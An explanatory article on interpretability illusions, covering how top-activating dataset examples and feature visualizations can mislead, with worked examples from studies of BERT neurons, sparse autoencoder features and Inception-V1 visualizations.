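# Interpretability illusions from dataset examples and feature visualizations

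## What are dataset examples and feature visualizations meant to show?

Dataset examples and feature visualizations are two ways of explaining what a single unit inside a neural network responds to. To collect dataset examples, a researcher runs many images or sentences through the network and keeps the ones that activate the unit most. To make a feature visualization, the researcher uses optimization to build an image from scratch that activates the unit as strongly as possible. In both cases, the researcher then looks for what these inputs have in common and names the unit after it, for example "curve detector" or "dog heads". Both are standard tools in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks.

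The idea comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat pictures on a screen while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe the same approach for artificial networks, where finding a unit's "preferred stimuli" gives a clue to what the unit is for.

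### Units, activations and directions

A network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit computes one entry in a layer's output list. Typically, it multiplies the incoming numbers by learned weights, adds the results and a constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. Its value on a given input is its activation. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same weights across the image to produce a grid of values called a channel. Here, "unit" also refers to a channel, as it does in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024).

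Suppose a layer has only two units, A and B, and three photographs produce the following (invented) activations.

| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | 0.6 × A − 0.8 × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | −0.8 |

The top-activating example for both units is the cat, although the car comes close behind on unit A. The last column shows a direction, which is a weighted combination of units treated as a single unit. On this direction the car comes first and the cat scores zero, so a researcher who studied it would think of cars, which neither unit's top example would suggest. A single unit is also a direction, with a weight of one on that unit and zero on all others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) therefore treat single neurons and randomly chosen directions alike, ranking sentences by their score on each.

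### One search in two places

Write $f(x)$ for the activation of a unit or direction on input $x$. Both methods look for

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x),$$

the input in the set $X$ on which $f$ is highest. The difference lies in $X$. For dataset examples it is a finite collection, and the search consists of computing $f$ on every member and sorting. Researchers usually keep several of the best inputs, often nine or ten. For feature visualization, $X$ is the space of all possible images. CaffeNet, the image classifier that Nguyen and colleagues use for their demonstrations, takes pictures 227 pixels square in three colors, so an input is a point with 154,587 coordinates. Nobody can list those points, and the search has to feel its way uphill.

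Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the general method activation maximization in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They first considered picking out the training or test samples that most excite a unit, but remarked that this restricted them "needlessly" to existing samples. They also saw practical problems in deciding how many samples to keep, how to combine them, and which part of each one mattered. Nguyen and colleagues add that a dataset may not contain the images that would be most informative about a unit.

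### From random noise to a legible image

A feature visualization starts as an image of random noise. The program computes the unit's activation on it, then the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose. It moves all the pixels a small step along the gradient and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon \, \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

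Feature visualization uses gradients much as training does, but it changes the image and keeps the weights fixed. For example, suppose a unit takes two pixels, $p$ and $q$, as input and has the activation $2p - q$ wherever that is positive. At $p = q = 0.5$, the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (2, −1). Adding a tenth of the gradient changes the pixels to 0.7 and 0.4 and doubles the activation to 1.0.

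Without a constraint, this rule would increase $p$ forever, so Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm (roughly, the overall intensity) of the real examples. For a unit in the first layer, the best image is then proportional to the unit's weights, so it directly shows what the unit computes. This proportionality doesn't hold in deeper layers. The ascent may also stop at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves even though a quite different image would do better.

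On large image networks, the basic recipe mostly produces noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that CaffeNet classifies as a bell pepper, though no human would see one in it. In *Feature Visualization*, the article that set the standard procedure, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) connect these patterns to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They attribute the patterns partly to layers that shrink the grid by skipping or merging positions, because these layers create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To get a picture that people can interpret, they change the recipe in two places.

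One change is that the program adjusts the strengths of the coarse and fine waves that add up to the image (its Fourier representation), rather than individual pixels. It scales them so that fine detail doesn't develop faster than broad shapes. It also changes the color coordinates to undo the correlations between color channels in the training images. The new coordinates don't move the peaks of $f$, but they can change which peak the ascent reaches. The 2017 article leaves open whether this happens in practice or whether the new coordinates only speed up the search.

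The other change is to transform the image at random before computing each gradient. At each of 2,560 steps, the program pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by at most five degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. Speckle that raises the activation only when it lines up exactly with the network's grid stops doing so after a shift of a few pixels, but a curve or a patch of fur still raises it.

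So a legible visualization reflects both the unit and someone's choices about what images should look like. *Feature Visualization* places those choices on a spectrum from no constraint, which produces adversarial noise, to the strongest constraint, which is simply searching through a dataset. Methods that search only among the outputs of an image generator trained on real pictures are close to the strong end. Their results are the most photorealistic, but it is also hardest to tell how much of each result comes from the network under study and how much from the generator.

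*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the 2017 procedure to visualize directions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses a later variant that fixes the strength of each of the image's component waves and optimizes only where their crests fall, which keeps the overall mix of coarse and fine detail natural. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off: dataset search is limited by finite data and may find only weakly activating examples, while optimization tends to produce strongly activating images unlike anything natural.

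### What the inventors hoped for

Erhan and colleagues cautiously proposed that a pattern that activates a unit most strongly "could be a good first-order representation" of what the unit does, and their experiments made them more confident. They trained two kinds of network on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images, then ran the ascent nine times per unit from different random starts. Most of a unit's runs ended at roughly the same pattern, and that pattern generally activated the unit it came from more strongly than it activated the other units. If a unit's response has a single peak, displaying that peak is a fair way to characterize the unit.

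When the patches grew modestly, from 144 pixels to 400 (20 pixels square), the runs no longer converged on a single peak. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked because digits and tiny patches are simple, and thought that expecting one simple picture per unit might be unrealistic for larger images. They expected convolutional networks to help. Those networks did make the images readable, but a readable image is not necessarily the only one for its unit.

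Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's main argument for optimizing images instead of looking through a dataset is that optimization separates the things that cause a unit's behavior from things that merely occur alongside those causes. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a bird on a branch. If the photograph activates a unit, it doesn't show whether the bird or the branch is responsible, and a dataset full of perched birds won't settle the question. An optimizer starting from noise should add a branch only if branches raise the activation. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues go further and write that feature visualization "establishes a causal link", because the optimizer added everything in the image to make the unit fire more.

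That argument is sound for the synthesized image, which was optimized to activate the unit. But photographs, which the network was built to handle, may activate the unit through a different pattern. *Zoom In* uses dataset examples to test how the unit behaves in practice and whether a second kind of input also activates it.

The 2017 article warned that even a genuine example can mislead by showing one facet of a unit and hiding the others. For one unit of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as InceptionV1, a single optimized image suggests the tops of dog heads, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then optimized several images at once, with a penalty for resembling one another. Some of the results had no eyes, but they all had fur. The dataset examples were consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. Dataset search has an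 advantage here because it can show inputs from the whole range of activations, while optimization usually produces one extreme. The article concludes, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding."

### Units with several meanings

Another unit in the same network was harder to interpret because its optimized images showed cats and foxes, but also cars. Three years later, *Zoom In* reported that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic, and they argue that this one is not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Language models also have polysemantic units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests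 and Korean text.

One suspected cause is superposition: a network may represent more things than it has units by giving each thing its own direction, so that every unit takes part in several. If so, the directions are what needs explaining, and someone has to find them. Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network trained on the activations of the network under study. It rewrites each list of activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

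$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a learned direction and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, never negative, is how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes large values of $f_i$, which leaves most of them at zero on any one input. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with its activation $f_i$.

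In the toy layer above, an SAE with $\mathbf{b}$ at zero might learn the three directions (0.8, 0.6), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The cat's activations (4, 3) are then 5 times the first direction, the car's (3, 0) are 3 times the second, and the tree's (0, 1) are 1 times the third. The SAE describes the two units with three features, only one of which is active for each photograph, so the cat and car that were mixed in unit A now have separate features. In their most closely studied run, Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features.

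SAE features come without labels, and researchers still mostly label them from their top-activating examples. SAEs now yield between a hundred thousand and ten million features per model, too many to inspect by hand. According to McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, the "workhorse" of labelling is to show a language model a feature's top-activating examples and ask for a short description. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes the same approach for vision models, using images instead of text. Some methods sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the explainer model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. Researchers also apply feature visualization to SAE features. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random noise and runs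 gradient ascent on SAE features instead of units.

### From the examples to a name

Whatever the thing being explained, the step from examples to a name rests on two inferences. One runs from a single dataset to all inputs. Whoever reads the top sentences from one collection, sees that they all ask about songs and concludes that the neuron encodes song titles is assuming that other text would have told the same story. In BERT, a language model, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it often did not, and they called the result an interpretability illusion: a clear and consistent explanation that fails beyond the evidence that suggested it. (The term also has a different use, for cases described by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, in which transplanting part of one input's activations into another changes a model's output as intended, but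 only by waking a pathway that is normally dormant.)

The other inference is from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly to all those that activate it less. Unit A in the table would be labeled "cat" based on its top example, but the car activates it three quarters as strongly. A feature visualization differs even more from the weaker inputs, because it isn't a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues found that one standard network processes feature visualizations very differently from real images through most of its layers.

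## Why does a BERT neuron seem to mean different things on different datasets?

Neuron 221 is one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final summary of a sentence. When Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked questions from Quora by this neuron's activation, the top ones were about the meanings of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top ones described historical events with dates. Among sentences from novels, the top ones had a third pattern. Each list on its own suggests a clear explanation of the neuron, but the other two lists contradict it.

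BERT puts a special marker in front of every input, and researchers often use the marker's last-layer vector to represent the whole sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT-base to compute this vector for 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons, and did the same for random directions in the same 768-dimensional space. Annotators judged whether each set of sentences had a pattern. These sets were mixed with sets of randomly chosen sentences, and the annotators didn't know which kind of set they were reading.

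| Sentences in the set | Number of sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Top-activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the number of sets using Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is far too large to be noise. The match between neurons and random directions is less certain, because with samples this small the true difference could be about 20 percentage points either way. The 25 neuron sets also come from four datasets, or about six per dataset, which is too few to compare the datasets.

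The patterns also changed between datasets. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with the same meaning on every dataset would have one.

We have no reason to expect a random direction to represent anything in particular, because BERT's training didn't single it out. So if its top sentences look as coherent as a neuron's, the coherence of the neuron's sentences isn't evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent what they have in common. It only shows that sorting sentences along a direction tends to bring similar ones to the top.

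### How the geometry produces a pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so each covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within those regions. They measured this clustering with a locality score, which was 0.026, compared with a comparison value of 0.010. Third, annotators sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

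An invented example shows how the first two causes work together. Suppose BERT's vectors had two coordinates instead of 768. Each row below stands for ten nearly identical sentences at the same position.

| Topic | Dataset | Position | First coordinate | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | Questions | (6, 1) | 6 | 4.4 |
| Travel | Questions | (5, 3) | 5 | 5.4 |
| Cooking | Questions | (4, 2) | 4 | 4.0 |
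| Battles | Encyclopedia | (−1, 4) | −1 | 2.6 |
| Rivers | Encyclopedia | (−2, 6) | −2 | 3.6 |
| Insects | Encyclopedia | (−3, 5) | −3 | 2.2 |

A researcher who ranks the questions by the first coordinate gets ten sentences about songs, and one who ranks the encyclopedia the same way gets ten about battles. Both lists are coherent, but songs and battles have nothing in common except that each group lies furthest to the right in its own dataset. The last column uses an arbitrary direction, and its lists are just as coherent, with travel for the questions and rivers for the encyclopedia. Every direction has some group that lies furthest along it, so the top of the list will look meaningful if groups consist of similar sentences.

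The researcher sees the second pattern only by ranking each dataset separately. In both columns, all thirty questions score higher than any encyclopedia sentence, so the top ten of a combined list would still be about songs or travel.

Annotators' tendency to see patterns that aren't there probably plays a smaller part. Both annotators saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets, where any pattern would be a coincidence. Even if they misread top-activating sets at the same rate, most of the patterns they saw there would be real similarities between sentences.

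### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

BERT's neurons may still carry some stable meaning even though their patterns change between datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a direction can relate to a concept. For a global concept, sentences express the concept more and more as one moves along the direction, wherever one starts. For a dataset-level concept, this holds throughout one dataset but not in the others. For a local concept, it holds only in a small region, such as the neighborhood of the top-activating sentences. In the invented example, "songs" would be a dataset-level concept if questions about songs became steadily more common along the whole first coordinate, and a local one if they only clustered at the far end. The list of top-activating sentences would look the same in both cases.

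Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the broader kinds by using tokens, the words and word pieces that BERT reads, as stand-ins for concepts. For each pair of a neuron and a token, they checked whether the token's frequency steadily rose or fell as the neuron's activation increased. About 23% to 30% of the pairs showed this pattern within a single dataset, but only 1.9% showed it in all four.

The paper's chance rate of 1.7% is for one dataset, so its closeness to the 1.9% doesn't show that the 1.9% is luck. The rate matches the odds that five values in random order rise or fall throughout, as only 2 of the 120 possible orders do. If the four datasets were independent, a pair would pass in all of them by luck less than once in ten million times.

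A stricter comparison uses the observed pass rate for each dataset. If about a quarter of pairs pass in each dataset independently, between 0.3% and 0.8% should pass in all four. The observed 1.9% is still at least twice that. Some of the excess could arise because certain tokens are common enough to give smooth trends in every dataset, while rare tokens give jagged ones. Even so, the figures are evidence for some global directions. If the 1.9% rate held for all 768 neurons, an average token would have about 15 neurons that track it in every dataset. Top-activating sentences from one dataset can't identify these neurons.

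### Single coordinates of a final-layer vector

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied mainly the last layer and looked at layers 2 and 7 only informally. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the numbers they studied are good candidates for meaningful units. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of vector in transformer networks such as BERT. One is the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The other is the activations inside the MLP layers, where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately.

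An MLP layer applies its activation function to each number separately, which makes the individual numbers special. The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and write to it by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different coordinates. *Softmax Linear Units* describes this difference by saying that MLP activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream doesn't. BERT's final-layer vector belongs to the residual stream, so this theory roughly predicts the finding that a neuron there does no better than a random direction.

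In practice the coordinates are not fully interchangeable. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter language model took extreme values. They then trained a version with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers' computations. It performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream. They tentatively attribute these values to Adam, the training algorithm, which scales the updates to each weight separately. If they are right, the extreme values are a by-product of training and aren't evidence that those coordinates represent anything.

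So we can't assume that the comparison with random directions applies to MLP neurons, which are more plausibly units of the network's own computation. The geometric argument still applies, because an MLP neuron also has a highest-ranking group of sentences in every dataset, and similar sentences are likely to activate it to a similar degree. Elhage, Hume and colleagues cite the BERT result as a warning about MLP neurons too. MLP neurons also don't usually look simple. In ordinary transformers with up to 50 billion parameters, the evaluators for *Softmax Linear Units* found one hypothesis that covered 80% of the strongest activations for only about 35% of neurons.

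### Next-token neurons and mixed corpora

In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) studied next-token neurons, which are MLP neurons that push a language model toward predicting one particular token, such as "go" or "as". They found these neurons by comparing each neuron's output weights with the model's vectors for the tokens in its vocabulary. They argue that next-token neurons are more likely to behave consistently across contexts than the neurons in the BERT study.

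They also drew their examples from the Pile, a large collection of text that includes code, books and academic writing. For each neuron, they took the 20 prompts out of 10,000 that activated it most, and used them to explain which attention heads (the components that move information between words) activated the neuron. In a check of 50 neuron-head pairs, the top prompts for every pair came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and for 46 pairs they came from three or more.

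The first argument is stronger, because the link between the neuron and its token comes from the weights and doesn't depend on the choice of examples. But it covers only the neuron's effect on the output. What activates the neuron can still vary with the text. For example, Neo and colleagues found that one attention head activates the "number" neuron in rankings ("number one") and another in phrases such as "passport number". In a corpus with only one of these uses, they would have found only one of the heads.

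The mixed corpus helps only if text from several sources reaches the top of the list, as it did here. In the invented example, one dataset takes all the top places, so mixing doesn't help. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

### Sparse autoencoder features on several corpora

A coordinate of BERT's vector has a value for every sentence, so a researcher can always list its top ten sentences, even on a dataset unrelated to what the coordinate represents. This contributes to the illusion, and SAE features don't share it. They are zero on most inputs, so a feature can be zero on every sentence in an unrelated dataset.

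In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that this happens fairly often. They ran the same features on 10,000 short sequences from each of four corpora: the Pile, a web collection called C4, Wikipedia, and computer code from GitHub. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, 258 of the sampled features were active in at least one corpus, but only 190 were active in all four.

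For each feature and corpus, a language model wrote an explanation from the ten sequences with the highest activations. A second model then used the explanation to predict the feature's behavior. In one test, called simulation, it estimated the activation at every token. In another, called detection, it sorted whole sequences into activating and non-activating ones. Van der Ben's group summarized the stability of the resulting scores as

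$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}},$$

the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. At 1, every feature keeps its score when the conditions change. Near 0, a feature's score under one condition says almost nothing about its score under another. The table gives results for Pythia-160M first and then for Apertus-8B, a larger model. The last column is the average similarity of the explanations, as measured by a text-embedding model.

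| What changed | Simulation (ICC) | Detection (ICC) | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Examples drawn from the same corpus | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.95 |

The second row gives reason to doubt that the first row shows the BERT effect again, despite the resemblance. Scores were about as unstable when the corpus stayed the same and only the choice of examples changed, so much of the instability must come from the scoring and not from features that change their meaning. Van der Ben and colleagues add that a feature with different scores on Wikipedia and the Pile may really be specific to one kind of text. That explanation doesn't work for the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. On the simulation test, the ten best-scoring features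 for those two corpora overlapped less than chance would predict.

The explanations changed less than the scores. Their similarity was only slightly lower across corpora than across draws from a single corpus, which is mildly reassuring. However, embedding models of this kind tend to give high similarities even to unrelated texts, so a similarity of 0.84 could occur even if the explanations differ in meaning. The experiment also generated and scored explanations separately on each corpus, whereas a direct test for the illusion would use an explanation generated from Wikipedia to predict activations on code.

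*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature of Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to keep its meaning on a second dataset. The feature appeared to track hallucination, meaning statements that a model makes up, on a dataset called RAGTruth, and its top examples from the SAE's own training corpus fit the same description. However, this is a single feature, and the comparison relies on reading examples. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and actual activations on 24 held-out cases, but that test used only RAGTruth.

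Other features respond to things that the available examples leave out. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that explanations of features in a multilingual setting mainly described the one or few languages that supplied the top examples, and missed languages in which the feature was active more weakly. *From Input to Output* (2026) measured a feature's response to candidate tokens placed in short, controlled sentence templates. One feature responded strongly to "endforeach", a keyword that closes a loop in the programming language PHP. The token ranked first in five of six templates and second in the other, but was missing from the feature's examples on Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers look up features.

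### Choosing the datasets

Bolukbasi and colleagues advise researchers to test an explanation on several datasets. The datasets should differ in kind, since two collections of questions may occupy the same region of BERT's embedding space. Researchers should rank each dataset's examples separately, so that the top examples don't all come from one dataset. They should also write the explanation before testing it, because a new explanation written for each dataset will fit that dataset's examples, as the three descriptions of neuron 221 did.

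More data of the same kind is not a substitute. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove guarantees for methods that choose the best-fitting concept for a neuron from a fixed list. Suppose that the fit is the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree, that the list has $|C|$ concepts and that the dataset has $n$ inputs. Then with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the chosen concept's true fit falls short of the best available one by at most

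$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 inputs and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most about 0.05. But "true fit" here means fit on the distribution the inputs came from. The theorem assumes the dataset is a random sample of that distribution, so it doesn't cover inputs from a different one.

The same limit applies to the stability check that Yan and colleagues propose. They resample the dataset (100 times in their experiments), rerun the method on each sample, and count how often each concept ranks first. This shows whether an explanation depends on a few inputs that happened to be in the dataset. But in the invented example, resampling the questions would produce "songs" almost every time, because no sample would contain a battle.

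## Do feature visualizations show how a network processes real images?

Top-activating sentences can mislead, but they are real text of the kind a language model normally processes. A network might, by contrast, process a feature visualization through different internal units than it uses for photographs. If so, the visualization would explain little beyond how the network responds to that image.

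To check for this possibility, Geirhos and colleagues fed finished visualizations back into Inception-V1 and compared the activations in each layer with those that photographs produce. They visualized units in the last layer, where it is clear what each unit should respond to because each stands for one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A good visualization of the "cat" unit should contain typical cat features such as paws, so it should activate many of the same intermediate units as photographs of cats.

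### The check in one layer

For every layer, Geirhos and colleagues measured how similar the activations were for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and a visualization of the same class. The same-class photographs show the highest similarity one could expect from a visualization, and the different-class photographs show how similar the activations are for unrelated images.

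Their measure was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the activations from highest to lowest. It is 1 if two images put a layer's activations in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order reverses the other. For $n$ activations without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks of activation $i$ in the two images. Here is an invented layer with five units.

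| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Correlation with first cat photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cat photo | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – |
| Second cat photo | 8 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Airplane photo | 5 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cat visualization | 12 | 40 | 15 | 31 | 2 | 0.3 |

In the first cat photo, the units rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. In the visualization they rank 4, 1, 3, 2, 5. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 0, 2 and 0. Their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The visualization's activations are much larger than the photographs', as they usually are in practice, but this doesn't affect the result because the correlation uses only the ranks.

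The last step rescales the correlation so that different-class photographs score 0 and same-class photographs score 1:

$$\frac{0.3 - 0.2}{0.8 - 0.2} \approx 0.17.$$

In this layer, the cat visualization is only about a sixth of the way from an unrelated photograph to another photograph of a cat.

The real network has 138 layers and sublayers, the largest with 802,816 values. Comparing photographs of different classes across ImageNet's whole validation set would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations for each and computed a fraction of the possible comparisons. They left out photographs that the network misclassified and the few layers in which the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, because rescaling those layers would mostly have magnified noise.

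The rescaled similarity stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for a cat photograph about as much as the activations for a pizza photograph did. The pattern was the same with cosine similarity and Pearson correlation.

Geirhos and colleagues grant that a visualization may differ from photographs in low-level features such as textures. But similarity stayed low into the middle of the network, and an image that explains how the network recognizes cats should resemble photographs at least in the layers that respond to parts of objects. The rise in similarity in the late layers is weaker evidence for the visualizations than it seems, because the optimizer built each image to activate a last-layer unit. The layers just before that unit therefore have to respond somewhat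 as they would to a real cat, whatever happened in earlier layers.

The measure may exaggerate the gap because it compares the 802,816 values, which are 64 channels at 112 × 112 positions, position by position. ImageNet photographs tend to show their main object near the center, while visualizations often repeat a motif across the whole frame. So even photographs of different classes share a layout that a visualization lacks, and a visualization could score near 0 even if it activates the same channels as the photographs but at different positions. Comparing each channel's average activation would help to show whether the channels differ or only the positions.

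### Unfamiliar images and altered networks

A reviewer asked whether visualizations fail the check only because they are unlike the network's training data. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recomputing the two photograph baselines on two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains newer photographs of the same classes, on which standard models are roughly 10% to 15% less accurate. NINCO contains only photographs of things that belong to none of ImageNet's classes. If unfamiliarity alone explained the failure, the network should also process two NINCO photographs of the same class differently from each other. On both datasets, the network still processed same-class photographs far more similarly than it processed visualizations and ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

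An ordinary distribution shift is therefore probably not the explanation, although Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that visualizations may lie further from ImageNet than NINCO does. The control also doesn't exactly match the original check, because both images in a NINCO pair are unfamiliar in the same way, whereas the check pairs a synthetic image with a photograph. A closer control would compare, for example, drawings of cats with photographs of cats. But even if the network processes visualizations differently because they are strange, they are still a poor guide to how it processes photographs.

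Networks can also be deliberately altered so that the visualizations no longer match the units' behavior on real images. Geirhos and colleagues did this, and in one case accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They call this a proof of concept and note that top-activating examples can also be manipulated.

### Can people predict activations from visualizations?

A visualization might still help someone predict which photographs will activate a unit, even if the network processes the visualization in an unusual way. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with channels of Inception-V1. In the main version of the task, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very weakly. They then had to pick which of two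 new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, activated it strongly.

In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with visualizations as references and 92% with photographs. Without references, it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Participants were also more confident with photographs and answered correctly almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, accuracy was 91% with photographs and 72% with visualizations. People with experience of such networks did no better than lay people, and channels that researchers had hand-picked for their clear visualizations were not significantly easier than random ones.

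Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage as references, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these explanations are meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. That is a good reason to compare how useful the references are, but it leaves open what the participants learned. If all the reference photographs show birds on branches, a participant can pick out the new bird photograph without knowing whether the bird or the branch activates the channel. The main argument for optimizing images was that it could separate what activates a channel from what often appears alongside it.

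*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested that argument directly. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square, 90 pixels wide, covering part of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. For example, if the unit responds to a bird in the photograph, someone who knows this should choose the copy with the bird uncovered. Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, and the two lead researchers did the task as experts.

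| Reference images | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Top-activating photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Some of each | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Every kind of reference helped the crowd workers a little, and none helped significantly more than the others. Two simple rules that don't use the references came close to the workers' accuracy. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was correct 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square hid the more uniform area.

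The experiment provides no evidence that visualizations are better at conveying causes, but it is a coarse test. A large square can cover both the bird and the branch, so knowing the cause precisely may not help. Accuracy was near chance for most units and tended to rise when the two copies differed more in activation. Smaller or better-fitted masks could still reveal an advantage that this experiment missed.

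Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the task with two different photographs again, testing 767 units in nine networks and collecting more than 130,000 responses. Participants were around 80% accurate when the references were photographs. Photographs helped participants more than visualizations did in every network where the researchers compared the two. This included a network trained to resist adversarial examples, although its visualizations were more helpful than those of most other networks. The researchers made no visualizations for vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, because they found no generally accepted method.

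They also made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by taking the test photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. The references stayed the same. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to chance with visualizations. So the 82% in the original experiment is closer to a ceiling than to a typical result. Borowski and colleagues had warned of this, having designed their task to get the best possible performance from participants.

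Geirhos and colleagues looked for a reason why some units are much easier for people to predict than others. For 84 units of Inception-V1, they ran gradient ascent from top-activating photographs and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between successive steps. People did better on units whose gradients turned less at the start of the ascent, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy. This fits the idea that simpler functions are easier to read from their visualizations. However, the evidence is preliminary, because accuracy was unrelated to a second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line.

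Testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception-V1 with studies like these would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces an automated measure whose predictions correlate well with the human results.

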